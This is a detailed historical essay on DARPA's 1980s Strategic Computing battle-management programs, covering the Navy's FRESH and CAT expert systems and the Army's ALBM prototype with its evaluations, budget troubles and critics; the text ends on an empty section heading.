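# DARPA's battle-management programs of the 1980s and their bearing on AI in military command

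## What DARPA promised commanders in 1983

Strategic Computing was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993. It aimed to develop machine intelligence, meaning computers that could interpret pictures and speech, answer questions in ordinary English, reason about a situation and plan. DARPA wanted to demonstrate these abilities in military uses, including battle management, its name for software that helps a commander see a problem, generate and compare options, write the plan and follow its execution. The work led to a system for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and another for Army corps planners.

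The founding document is DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, with $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. The program cost about $1 billion over the decade, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of a group of computer scientists who opposed the program.

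### What a staff does, and why it was slow

Generals and admirals plan with a staff of officers, who gather information about the enemy and their own forces, work out several courses of action (alternative plans for the commander to choose from), compare them, and turn the chosen one into detailed orders. In 1983 this work took a great many people, and computers gave them only limited help.

DARPA argued that command staffs had more work to do and less time to do it. Faster, longer-range weapons made battles bigger and quicker. Deception and camouflage delayed the information staffs needed, and the less they knew, the more options they had to work through. Commands had grown large and labor-intensive as a result. The argument is plausible, but the chapter on the military challenge in DARPA's plan gives no figures for how long staffs took to prepare a plan or how quickly they needed to do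 it.

DARPA used a story about a radar from a recent, unnamed war to explain why existing computers could not simply take over some of the load. The radar tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same model and sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not change the program. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days. Planning staffs constantly face surprises like this, so DARPA wanted software whose logic people could change quickly.

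### Expert systems

DARPA's candidate was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules and facts collected from human experts to one kind of problem. According to *Mind Games*, a Processed World essay hostile to the AI of the time, such a program usually has two parts. The knowledge base stores the rules and facts about a narrow subject, and the inference engine searches it for rules whose conditions match the case at hand.

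An invented example may help. Suppose that a naval system holds two rules:

- IF a ship's sonar is broken, THEN the ship cannot hunt submarines.
- IF a ship cannot hunt submarines AND its present task is to hunt submarines, THEN look for a replacement.

An officer enters the fact that one ship's sonar has failed. The first rule matches, so the program applies it, which engineers call "firing" the rule, and adds its conclusion to the stored facts. If the ship is hunting a submarine, the second rule now matches too, and the program starts looking for another ship. If the officer asks why the program is looking for a replacement, it can print the two rules that fired. If the Navy later fits a second sonar to its ships, someone only has to edit the first rule.

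These two properties, explanation and easy revision, attracted DARPA. The technology was also in use. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of a 1985–86 exhibit, reports that several hundred systems were then at work in industry. DARPA's own list of successes included medical diagnosis, analysis of oil-well measurements and locomotive maintenance. Most of the listed programs interpreted evidence without an opponent trying to mislead them, which is easier than interpreting evidence in a battle.

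### From the first alert to the operation plan

In section 5.1.3 of the plan, DARPA described battle management as a cycle. The software would alert the commander to a developing problem and generate possible responses. It would evaluate each response, even though the outcome was uncertain and the commander's goals might conflict. Once the commander chose one, the software would help carry it out and monitor the results. The cycle would start again when circumstances changed.

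DARPA wrote that no existing system directly addressed each of these steps. The World Wide Military Command and Control System, the Pentagon's global network of command computers, supplied data that helped people notice problems and think of options. The staff still did all the thinking, such as inventing an option or trading one goal against another.

The plan's worked example is a carrier battle group, an aircraft carrier and its escort ships. The system would display the battle area, with enemy and friendly forces, the electronic-warfare situation, the strike plan and the weather. It would list hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking. It would then draw up courses of action and use a very fast, rule-based simulation to project a likely outcome for each. Finally, it would score the outcomes on criteria such as protecting the group, damaging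 the enemy and following the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may shoot), and explain the scores.

The commander would then choose. The system would write the operation plan, send it out, and compare events with what the simulation had predicted. A large gap would indicate that the staff needed to replan. After every phase of the fighting, the system would modify its own rules based on what had happened.

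DARPA quantified these promises. The table compares its battle-management target with the systems of the time and two other goals in the same plan.

| | Rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert system in 1983 | about 2,000 | 50–100 firings a second |
| Self-driving reconnaissance vehicle | about 6,500 | 7,000 firings a second |
| Battle management for a carrier group | some 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |
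| General goal for expert systems | 30,000 | 12,000 firings a second, at up to five times real time |

The speeds are hard to compare because they are in different units. Firing a single rule in a 1983 system could take tens of thousands of instructions. Assuming 50,000 instructions per firing, a machine that ran 10 billion instructions a second could fire 200,000 rules a second, at least 2,000 times the 1983 rate. The real gain in reasoning would have been smaller, since DARPA expected later rules to be far more complex. The most powerful conventional computers ran at 30 to 40 million instructions a second, so the target required a machine roughly 250 to 330 times faster.

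Talking to the system would take even more computing power. DARPA estimated that understanding English would require another billion instructions a second, and that recognizing a 10,000-word vocabulary from any speaker would require about 20 billion. It set 1990 as the date for a planning assistant that could hold a conversation about the task and 1992 for the speech recognition.

Faster machines could not supply the rules, however. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher quoted in Processed World, traced the power of expert systems to knowledge "painstakingly culled from human experts". DARPA likewise said that the slowest part of building a system was getting experts to put their knowledge into words and programmers to put those words into a usable form. It estimated that battle management would need 20,000 rules, ten times as many as the average program. Section 5.1.3 gives no basis for that estimate,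 whereas DARPA had reached its figure for the self-driving vehicle by scaling up from laboratory experiments. The agency hoped that future software would take in knowledge directly from experts, texts and data.

### Why a research plan promised products

Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing, ran DARPA's computing office. He wanted to fund the technology base (chips, new computer designs and general AI software) and let military uses grow out of it. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not believe Congress or the armed services would pay for that. Few people in Washington thought Kahn's version would win support, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper therefore built the pitch around three military systems, which he also hoped would steer the research.

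In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, rewrite the plan. In Kahn's drafts, better chips made better computers possible, and better computers made AI possible. Conway started instead with the applications, which set the requirements for the AI software, then the computers, and finally the chips. DARPA called this "pull". The self-driving vehicle was to pull machine vision, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots was to pull speech recognition, and battle management was to pull the understanding of English. All three needed expert systems. Each of the three armed services could also see something for itself in the list.

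The military had paid for most American AI research since around 1960 but had not tied the work to specific products until the 1980s, according to *Computing, research, and war*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*.

Kahn thought that nobody could specify such products in advance. Research might lead to something useful, but a project with one fixed goal would spend its money on keeping to that goal. An engineer who started designing a battle-management system in 1984 also faced a practical difficulty. The engineer could design for computers that did not exist yet and risk having nothing to run the system on, or buy computers already on the market, in which case the application would not drive any new technology. The plan sets many dates by which one group's results should reach another, but it includes no procedure for handling late results.

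Cooper was probably right about the politics. Alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build AI computers, helped win Congress's approval for the program, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. But Kahn had the better argument about the engineering. DARPA partly conceded it when it warned in the plan that the choice of applications might change and that a land combat system might suit the program better than a naval one.

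### The critics of 1984

The most persistent opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which had begun at the same Xerox center in 1981 as a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. Three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, attacked the program in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. The magazine *Computers and People* (1985) also published their assessment of the plan. Ornstein knew military computing firsthand, having worked early on at SAGE, the computerized air-defense network of the 1950s.

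Finn and DuPont report that CPSR's members had argued about whether to object on moral or purely technical grounds. The *Bulletin* article used both. The three wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Because they saw this limit as fundamental, they would "argue against using them for decision-making in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

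DARPA had started from the same weakness. In the radar story, a computer acted inappropriately in a situation nobody had anticipated, and DARPA's proposed remedy was rules that people could read and edit. But people can correct a rule only after they notice the fault. With an expert system in the radar, the forces in the field might have fixed it in hours instead of days, but they would still have lost the first four aircraft. DARPA also promised that the system would revise its own rules between phases of a battle, which makes the problem worse because in section 5.1.3 it gave nobody the job of checking the revisions.

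CPSR's members also asked whether anyone should build machines that make life-and-death decisions, and whether a battle-management program could ever draw the fine distinctions these decisions need. For the carrier group, the plan clearly leaves the choice to the commander, who selects the course of action after the system has explained its reasoning. This makes the system a decision aid, meaning software that informs or advises the person who decides. That is a fair but limited answer, because the commander would be choosing from options that the machine had generated and scored with its own simulation.

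For defense against nuclear missiles, by contrast, DARPA wrote that a system would have to react so quickly that people would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automation, and that the factors bearing on the decision would be very complex and unpredictable. Ornstein and the others expected software to fail under those conditions, and in missile defense failure would do the most harm. DARPA could not treat missile defense as a separate matter, because its battle-management section listed it among the uses that much of the same hardware and software would support, with different data. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports a related worry from Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer and a founder of CPSR, that expert systems in Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile shield, would cut experts off from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. In 1984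 Cooper moved DARPA's missile-defense research to the new office that ran the initiative, which removed the most automated application from Strategic Computing.

The plan's text supports the complaint about inflated claims more than it supports the others. DARPA wrote that expert systems had already matched capable humans at analyzing a situation, but conceded elsewhere in the plan that software for planning and reasoning was less well developed than vision, speech or language. Battle management chiefly needed planning. The Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon, endorsed DARPA's applications in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), but two members of the panel had similar doubts and dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought that the program favored glamorous ideas over feasible ones. Robert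 Everett, the president of the MITRE Corporation, thought that the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers.

Neither the dissenters nor CPSR slowed the program. Most computer scientists welcomed the money, which added to DARPA's existing research budget. Jon Jacky, a critic of the program, calls its academic defenders' arguments "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a summary of his own writings from those years.

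### One application becomes three

In 1984 DARPA divided Strategic Computing into twelve programs, three of them for battle management. The Carrier Battle Group program kept the ship-based system from the original plan, which built on earlier DARPA and Navy work aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. The Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program (FCCBMP) would serve the Pacific Fleet's headquarters ashore, an application the 1983 plan had mentioned only as a possible addition. AirLand Battle Management (ALBM) was named after the Army's war-fighting doctrine of the time.

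DARPA spent $49 million on Strategic Computing in fiscal 1984, about $7 million of it on military applications. In that first year the Army program awarded one contract, for a preliminary study to define what it should build, while the fleet headquarters program awarded five.

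## The Navy program at Pearl Harbor: how it worked and what it delivered

The Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor had to know where each ship was, what it was scheduled to do, and whether its equipment and crew were fit to do it. When a ship broke down, the staff had to find a replacement. DARPA's program for the headquarters, FCCBMP, began with this job and was to include five expert systems. The first, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), was to track readiness and help the staff assign ships.

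### The test bed

DARPA and the Navy built a test bed in a room near the command center. Its computers received the same real data as the headquarters but were kept separate from operations, so an error could not affect ships at sea. Experienced officers and technicians tried each prototype under working conditions and told the developers what to change. The Navy also set the requirements, so DARPA did not have to guess what a fleet staff needed.

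The hardware arrived in 1985, and the test bed was running by March 1986. The developers installed the first version of FRESH in June and demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy two months later. Good Science Project dates the start of work on FRESH to 1984, while other accounts give 1985. The earlier date may refer to the first contracts and the later one to the first programming.

The fullest description of FRESH is a master's thesis by a Navy supply officer, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988). Texas Instruments and BTG developed the system. A Texas Instruments employee asked officers on the fleet staff how they made their choices, and programmers turned the answers into rules in LISP, a programming language popular in AI. The developers started with one small problem, such as whether one ship could replace another,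 and quickly gave the officers a program that handled it, without first designing the whole system. They then delivered new or corrected pieces every 45 to 90 days.

### Where the data came from

"Live data" covered several kinds of delivery, some of them slow. The table shows how information reached FRESH in early 1988, according to Sherwood.

| Information | Route into FRESH |
|---|---|
| Positions of US ships and of Soviet, Chinese and other foreign forces | Automatic, in real time |
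| Readiness ratings and ships' position reports | Automatic, every six hours |
| Weapons aboard; quarterly schedules | Magnetic tape, twice a week |
| Equipment fitted to each ship | Magnetic tape, every three to five months |
| Equipment failures; ship movements; deployment dates; fuel prices | Typed in by hand |

Somebody had to type in reports of breakdowns, the kind of event FRESH was meant to deal with. The Navy planned to automate this step in the summer of 1988. Weapons data came by tape because of an oversight by the designers of the automatic link. Ships' readiness reports already listed the weapons aboard, but the link passed on only each ship's position and rating.

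The equipment lists were the weakest part. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory in San Diego, supplied a list for the first ship of each class, and FRESH treated every later ship in the class as identical. The Navy's parts center thought that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. Sherwood also found duplicate records, empty fields and wrong entries. When FRESH gave a bad answer, the developers had trouble telling whether the program or the data was at fault, which almost doubled the time they needed to fix the problem.

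### Replacing a ship

Ships reported their combat readiness on a scale where C3 meant marginally ready and C4 meant not ready. The staff gave FRESH threshold values for the equipment, personnel, training and support that a ship needed for its main mission. When a ship's report crossed a threshold, FRESH issued an alert.

Sherwood reprints one of the Naval Ocean Systems Center's practice scenarios, which shows the next step. In March 1987 the cruiser *Worden* is about to leave Pearl Harbor to sail through the Sea of Japan. The mission requires a surface-search radar, a sonar and a particular three-dimensional air-search radar. The air-search radar fails, and the ship reports that its ability to fight aircraft has dropped.

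An officer at the headquarters first asks FRESH how long the repair will take. If it will take too long, the officer asks which other cruisers in Pearl Harbor carry the same radar and calls up the schedules of two candidates, *Halsey* and *Fox*. The officer then asks whether *Halsey*'s radar is working and how much fuel the ship has.

FRESH could also run the search itself. It looked for ships that met the officer's capability thresholds and checked them against the Navy's limits on time away from home. Under those limits, a ship deployed for at most six months and then worked from its home port for twelve. FRESH ranked the candidates by how well they could do the mission. For each one, it could estimate the sailing time and fuel cost and list the operations the ship would miss. The officer could then ask why the first ship ranked above the second. Sherwood thought this feature indispensable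 because no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing how the computer had reached it.

However, an explanation could rest on a wrong fact. FRESH used the equipment list for the first ship of a class to determine what was installed on the others, including whether *Halsey* had the right radar. If the list was wrong for *Halsey*, the program would have chosen the ship for a reason that looked sound, and only someone who knew the ship would have caught the mistake.

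Officers could also test hypothetical changes, such as replacing one ship with another or lowering a ship's rating to C4, and FRESH would work out the consequences without changing the real data. Sherwood considered this the system's greatest strength.

### Asking questions in English

Staff officers had previously relied on computer operators to query the machines. FRESH let users build English-like sentences from a menu and translated them into its own commands. Such a menu keeps users from asking something the program cannot interpret, but it also limits what they can say.

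IRUS, a natural-language interface from the research company BBN, let users phrase questions freely. *Out of the Laboratory*, by Weischedel, Walker and colleagues, describes how BBN moved IRUS out of its own offices. BBN gave the Naval Ocean Systems Center software for building the language data, and the Center used it to write dictionary entries and "case frames", which record the roles that go with a word. As a hypothetical example, the frame for "deploy" might include roles for a ship, a destination and a date.

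Suppose an officer types, "Which cruisers in Pearl Harbor have a working air-search radar?" IRUS looks up the words in its dictionary and works out the grammar. Its frames connect "have" to its subject and object. A model of the naval world identifies a cruiser as a kind of ship and a radar as a kind of equipment. A final set of rules turns the result into a search that fits the database's layout.

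At the demonstration in the summer of 1986, IRUS had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including proper names and naval terms, and it answered questions phrased in the operations staff's usual wording. IRUS processed text, although Good Science Project treats it as a speech recognizer. Its vocabulary therefore counts toward DARPA's goals for understanding English, not its separate goal for speech.

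IRUS was one of the few cases in which an application pulled research out of the laboratory, as DARPA had intended. Within three years of the 1983 plan, this research system was answering questions at a fleet headquarters. It is less clear how much the staff relied on it afterward. Sherwood, writing about FRESH in 1988, describes the menu but does not mention IRUS.

### From fifteen hours to ninety minutes

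By 1987 FRESH could do work in ninety minutes that usually took the staff fifteen hours, and the Navy was using it routinely to monitor the readiness of its Pacific ships. This is the program's best-known result. Good Science Project argues that it deserves more trust than most research results because the system was already running at Pearl Harbor on the fleet's own data. That is a good reason to believe FRESH worked outside the laboratory, but its article does not specify who timed the work, what the task was, or whether fifteen hours meant one officer's time or a whole team's.

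Sherwood visited Pearl Harbor, watched the staff update records of ships' breakdowns and decide how to respond, and reported that jobs which had taken several hours by hand now took minutes. The Atlantic Fleet's staff in Norfolk, Virginia, who had no such system, could need several people and a full working day or more to find one replacement ship. This independent evidence makes a large saving easy to believe, but nobody can check the measurement behind the exact tenfold figure.

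Speed also let the Pacific staff consider hypothetical questions, which took so much labor in Norfolk that the staff there rarely asked them. If a ship reported a small fault that might grow, the Pacific staff could look for a substitute in advance, while the Norfolk staff would probably wait until the ship could no longer do its mission before changing the schedule.

Sherwood was much more skeptical about how far the Navy depended on FRESH. In March 1988, nearly two years after its installation, its real-time operational uses were still "very limited". Its main use was producing a daily summary of alerts for the staff's meetings. The summary listed the ships with poor ratings but left out the reasons, which made it less useful. A poor rating could mean a major equipment failure or just a gap in training, so officers had to go back to FRESH to find out which.

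FRESH was less effective at long-range scheduling. The headquarters told Sherwood that FRESH generated five-year schedules for its ships, but the system needed quarterly schedules that people still prepared by hand, which could take weeks or months. FRESH also built the plan around the maintenance of the largest ship in each group and assumed that the escorts would always sail with it. Destroyers and carriers have different maintenance schedules, so the escorts' schedules lost credibility after about the first year.

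None of this shows whether FRESH helped the staff choose better ships. Accounts of FRESH credit it with more accurate as well as faster decisions, and Sherwood mentions preliminary results in which it matched the staff on quality. But the example that follows in the thesis is about time, and Sherwood states that the thesis was not meant to prove effectiveness. The Naval Ocean Systems Center wrote 22 short test exercises, but these tested whether people could operate the menu.

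Sherwood cites a comparison in which MYCIN, an expert system for blood infections, did at least as well as most human specialists, but reports no such comparison for FRESH. The Navy could have run one by giving the same set of breakdowns to FRESH's users and to officers working by hand, then asking other officers to judge the choices without knowing who had made them.

### The other four systems and the missing computers

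FRESH covered the beginning of the cycle that DARPA had described in 1983, detecting a problem and suggesting which ship to send. The other four systems were to do the harder work. The Capabilities Assessment Expert System (CASES) was to compare the strength of US and hostile forces, CAMPSIM was to simulate the outcomes of different courses of action, OPGEN was to write operation plans, and STRATUS was to help with strategy for a whole theater of war.

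Work on CASES began in August 1987, nearly a year late, probably because of budget trouble. Work on the other three began in 1988 at the earliest.

The trouble had started in December 1985, when President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. Reagan exempted military pay and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb their share of the cuts. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal 1986. After the cuts and a $12 million set-aside by Congress for a computing center at Syracuse University, DARPA had about $104 million for the program. It received $102 million in 1987.

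DARPA's work on parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors running at once, suffered most. The 1986 budget for this work fell from nearly $40 million in January to less than $25 million by August. DARPA bought far fewer of the experimental machines than it had planned, and battle management did not get the expected machines.

FRESH could manage without the fast machine DARPA had wanted for a carrier group, because looking up schedules and ranking ships did not require that much speed. Sherwood records one modest effect of the limited hardware, that the computers lacked the memory to draw detailed maps of small seas. The lack of a faster machine mattered more for CAMPSIM, since DARPA had wanted one largely to run the very fast simulation in the 1983 plan. The program therefore never fairly tested DARPA's idea that much faster computers would let software predict the course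 of a battle.

### CAT on the *Carl Vinson*

The ship-based program produced the Combat Action Team (CAT), which Carnegie Mellon University developed for the carrier *Carl Vinson* to assess threats to a carrier group and recommend responses. Carnegie Mellon also planned a tool that would interview officers and turn their answers into new rules, which might have sped up the slowest part of building an expert system.

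The Navy installed CAT in early 1986 and concluded from fleet exercises in May that the system was useful. An improved version followed in August and went with the ship on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. The system could not keep up with events in real time, which was a serious limitation because it was supposed to warn of attack.

CAT's developers at Carnegie Mellon also worked without access to much of its knowledge base, which was classified. They had no security clearances and did not want any, so they guessed what kind of information the Navy would need and invented data to test the program. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which added the real knowledge. The Center removed everything classified before returning the system to Pittsburgh, so the researchers could not see what the Navy had added or how it was using it.

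Good Science Project considers this a small drawback compared with the benefit of having such good researchers on the project, and the Center did reduce the problem by sending its own people to Pittsburgh for long stays. The experience at Pearl Harbor suggests the drawback was more serious, because many of FRESH's worst faults were in its data, and its developers found them hard to trace even with direct access to the database.

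### Two systems out of five

The Navy got two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis, FRESH and most likely CASES. Good Science Project concludes that the naval projects "clearly accomplished their short term goals", which is fair by the standards of Strategic Computing. DARPA canceled the program's self-driving vehicle in April 1988, and its assistant for fighter pilots never reached an operational cockpit. FRESH did practical work for people who wanted it, and had cost about $10 million after two years in use.

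FRESH succeeded at a narrower task than the name "battle management" implies. Finding a replacement for the *Worden* requires information about the Navy's own ships, whose crews are trying to report the truth. The 1983 plan had called for software that could infer an enemy's intentions and predict the result of a fight. FRESH displayed the positions of foreign forces, but its central task did not require predicting what they would do. Its record therefore supports using expert systems to manage a fleet, but provides very little evidence about using them in combat.

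The Atlantic Fleet wanted FRESH too. Sherwood found that the system could take in the Atlantic's data without changes, because both fleets filed the same standard reports. The staff in Norfolk asked for four changes to what came out:

- FRESH should send updated schedules down the chain of command automatically (six months of work for one person).
- It should draw finer maps, especially of the Mediterranean (three months, once the computers had more memory).
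- It should include the ships of NATO allies as possible replacements, since the Atlantic commander also held a NATO command (nine to twelve months).
- It should let the staff switch each ally's ships on or off, in case some countries stayed out of a crisis (six months).

Sherwood estimated that the four changes would take at least 27 months of labor, spread over at least nine calendar months. These are one officer's estimates, since Texas Instruments would not quote a price without a contract. They exclude the database redesign that Sherwood had separately called for and any changes to FRESH's internal reasoning rules, which the thesis did not examine. Those rules came from officers in the Pacific, and some might have needed rewriting for the Atlantic, where control of ships was less centralized. Sherwood had little doubt that the transfer would go ahead if Congress paid for it, but warned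 that the money might not come through.

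## The Army program: planning a corps battle in two hours

A corps is an army formation of two or more divisions, usually with tens of thousands of soldiers. Under AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine from 1982, corps planners had to plan simultaneous attacks on the enemy's front line and the reinforcements far behind it, which meant coordinating tanks, artillery and aircraft over a large area.

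DARPA estimated that a corps staff took three days to prepare a battle plan. The target for ALBM was two hours, but the public record appears to contain no timed trial in which a staff used it to plan a corps battle.

### Three planners and a toolkit

The planning software, FORCES, was to consist of three cooperating expert systems. MOVES(C) would help a corps staff plan its maneuver, MOVES(D) would help a division staff do the same, and FIRES(C) would plan the corps's artillery fire. The systems had to cooperate because their tasks overlapped. For example, guns can support an attack only if they are within range of the tanks' route, so a change of route may require a new artillery plan.

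A second package, STARS, contained the tools for building such systems. Wedlake and Hirschberg wrote in *AirLand Battle Management Program decision aids for battle management planning* (1991) that these tools let developers build further programs quickly and let soldiers add new knowledge. If soldiers could add knowledge themselves, STARS would ease the slowest part of building an expert system.

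TRW, a company, and the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, developed TEMPLAR (Tactical Expert Mission Planner) to help NATO plan air missions in Central Europe.

### From the first contract to 1991

After the preliminary study of 1984, the Army agreed in 1985 to share ALBM's cost. DARPA invited bids in January 1986, and by the fall it had chosen four contractors: the MITRE Corporation, Cognitive Systems, Advanced Decision Systems and Lockheed Electronics.

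The Army had good reason to be interested in the software, which could train staffs as well as help them in war. AI "cells" at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, Fort Sill in Oklahoma and elsewhere collected the expert knowledge, and the contractors handed over each prototype for testing as soon as it was ready. ALBM therefore began with the same close contact between developers and users that had helped FRESH at Pearl Harbor.

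Two early results looked promising. MITRE built ANALYST, an experimental expert system, for the 9th Infantry Division at Fort Lewis, Washington, and it received enthusiastic reviews. The reviews show that soldiers liked the idea of such a system, but not that it improved anyone's plans. In the fall of 1987 BBN demonstrated JANUS in the ALBM program. JANUS succeeded IRUS, the natural-language interface at Pearl Harbor, and BBN designed it to cope with vague or confusing questions.

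The Army's Communications-Electronics Command was separately developing an experimental expert system for corps planners. *Artificial Intelligence* (Barbone, Crocker and colleagues, 1987), a study by a group of Army lieutenant colonels, focused on this system.

Four years later, ALBM was still not a working field system. In 1991, Wedlake, who worked at Lockheed, and Hirschberg described it as a "prototype demonstration project".

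### The prototype of 1992

By 1992 two Army commands, one for training and doctrine and one for equipment, were running ALBM as an "advanced technology demonstration". Lockheed's Austin division was writing the software. The initial focus had moved from the corps to the division, and the two main parts had been renamed MET4 and FITE. MET4 was to analyze the terrain, the enemy and the Army's own forces, and to warn the staff when a battle departed from the plan. FITE was to develop courses of action, play them out in a simulated battle and compare them.

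The Army Research Institute, which studied how soldiers work with their equipment, assessed version 1.2 of the prototype between August 1992 and March 1993. Five of its six assessments appeared in 1994 under the same main title, *Evaluation of the AirLand Battle Management Advanced Technology Demonstration Prototype Version 1.2*. Rappold and Flanagan (1994) examined the screens and controls. Flanagan (1994) examined a tool that projected units' strength, and Riedel, McKeown and colleagues (1994) examined one that compared routes. McKeown (1994) reviewed the tool that found the routes, and a second McKeown report (1994) covered 19 terrain displays.

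These assessments have limits. The institute assessed version 1.2, an interim version, to find faults while Lockheed could still fix them. The officers who judged the route tools and terrain displays saw slides or color prints, because the researchers wanted opinions about the method and not the screens. Only three officers took part in one review and six in the other two. Most importantly, FITE, the software that was supposed to produce a course of action, was not ready, so the institute could examine only the groundwork for one.

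### From an objective to a route

If a division had orders to take a town, its staff could use the software to find a route for a brigade. An officer entered a starting point, the objective and the size of the unit, and the software returned an avenue of approach, a corridor wide enough for the unit to advance along. McKeown's report describes how the tool worked.

The software used Army map data that classed ground as GO, SLOW-GO or NO-GO for vehicles. It counted towns as NO-GO, merged clusters of NO-GO ground into blocks and ignored isolated specks. It drew the shortest line between each pair of neighboring blocks to mark a gap that a unit might pass through. Together the lines and blocks divided the map into cells, and the software stored the percentage of SLOW-GO ground in each passable cell.

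The tool represented a unit as little more than a width. Army doctrine gave every size of unit a minimum frontage, and the tool rejected any gap narrower than that. A brigade that needed 3 kilometers could not use a gap of 2.9 kilometers unless the officer allowed 100 meters of squeeze. If the whole brigade could not get through, the officer could let the tool look for separate routes for its battalions and average those routes into one.

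The goal was the shortest travel time. At each step, the tool estimated the total time for every partial route and extended the most promising one:

estimated total time = time used so far + straight-line distance left ÷ SLOW-GO speed

If a route came to a dead end, the tool went back to the next best. This is a sensible way to search, but the formula can overestimate the time a good route will take because it assumes that all the ground ahead is slow. In a made-up example, route A has used 1 hour and has 10 kilometers left, while route B has used 1.5 hours and has 6 kilometers left. At a SLOW-GO speed of 5 kilometers an hour, the estimates are 3 hours for A and 2.7 for B, so the tool extends B. If B reaches the town in 2.7 hours, the search stops. But if A's last 10 kilometers were open ground that the brigade could cover in an hour, A would have taken only 2 hours.

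The officers noticed a more visible fault. The tool drew its route through the midpoint of every gap, so the line wandered. In the example they saw, a battalion's route through part of Germany swung south across a block of NO-GO ground because the program had joined two midpoints with a straight line.

The tool also took no account of roads, bridges, rivers, concealment or the boundaries between neighboring units. Some of this information was already in the prototype, because its tool for comparing routes used data on roads, obstacles and concealment. McKeown pointed out that planners normally consider such things while choosing a route. ALBM found the route first and considered them afterward.

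McKeown concluded that the tool was of "marginal usefulness" and not adequate for use. The officers liked the idea and thought an improved version would help divisions and corps, but they would still have treated its routes as suggestions and drawn their own. They expected a planner drawing a route by hand over the terrain displays to generally do better than the automatic tool.

### Choosing between routes

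Once the staff had two or more routes, another tool ranked them on 13 measurements, such as length, forest cover and the number of road segments. For each measurement, the best route scored 1, the worst scored 0 and the others fell in between. The officer set weights for the measurements and for the broader factors they belonged to, and the tool multiplied the scores by the weights and added the results.

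With this method, a trivial difference can be decisive. The table simplifies an example from Riedel and colleagues, for a mission in which forest cover and a short route are both advantages.

| | Route A | Route B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 20% (score 0) | 22% (score 1) | 7 |
| Length | 5 miles (score 1) | 20 miles (score 0) | 3 |
| Weighted total | 3 | 7 | |

Route B wins because it has two percentage points more forest, even though it is four times as long. The officer may well have meant that forest cover generally matters more than length, but not that this tiny difference in cover outweighs 15 extra miles. Riedel and colleagues recommended either scoring each measurement on a fixed scale or asking officers to weigh the actual differences between the routes. The tool also counted some things more than once. Length, for instance, entered the total through several measurements,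 so the weights the tool used differed from those the officer set.

A staff preparing a defense faced a worse problem. When it used the tool to rank the enemy's possible routes, the route that was best for the defenders came first. But a defending staff mainly wants to know which route the enemy will probably take. That route is more likely to be near the bottom of the list, so an officer in a hurry could easily prepare for the wrong attack.

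The three officers in this review also objected to the tool's vocabulary. The Army had taught them to judge terrain by a standard list of factors, including observation, cover, obstacles and key terrain. The tool rearranged these under headings such as "vulnerability" and gave some familiar words new meanings. One officer warned that a product commanders did not recognize would be "a toy for the analyst". Another called the lack of data on bridges a fatal flaw, since many bridges cannot carry tanks. Such basic complaints are surprising seven years after the program began, given how much effort the Army had put into collecting its experts' knowledge.

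Riedel and colleagues judged the design "not acceptable" as it stood. When they asked the officers whether they would use the results, one answered "probably" and two were uncertain.

### Projecting a unit's strength

A staff also needs to know what condition its units will be in when the attack starts. ALBM's projection tool estimated each battalion's fuel, ammunition, personnel and equipment at a future time. Flanagan examined it alone, because Lockheed had supplied too little documentation for officers to review it properly.

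The tool drew its figures from an Army planning manual whose only table of equipment losses covered main battle tanks in defensive or delaying operations. Lockheed applied that table to all equipment, including helicopters and howitzers, and to attacking units. It also replaced the manual's percentages with fixed numbers of vehicles. If the tool predicted that a battalion would lose six tanks, it also subtracted six of every other type of vehicle, which could eliminate a type the battalion had only a few of.

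The tool also estimated that a unit with a quarter of its equipment would burn as much fuel as one with all of it, and that a unit in reserve would burn as much as one attacking. It then combined its four estimates into a single score for combat effectiveness, which Flanagan found to be wrong. Officers could not correct the score, but a second tool used it to compare the strength of the two sides. An error in a loss table could therefore carry through the analysis into the single number a planner saw.

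The prototype was also a long way from working with live data. A programmer had typed in the units' missions and timings, so the projection tool worked only for that one scenario. Officers who saw a demonstration still thought projecting a unit's status would be very useful, but they were judging only the idea because the demonstration left no time to examine the calculations.

### What the officers found usable

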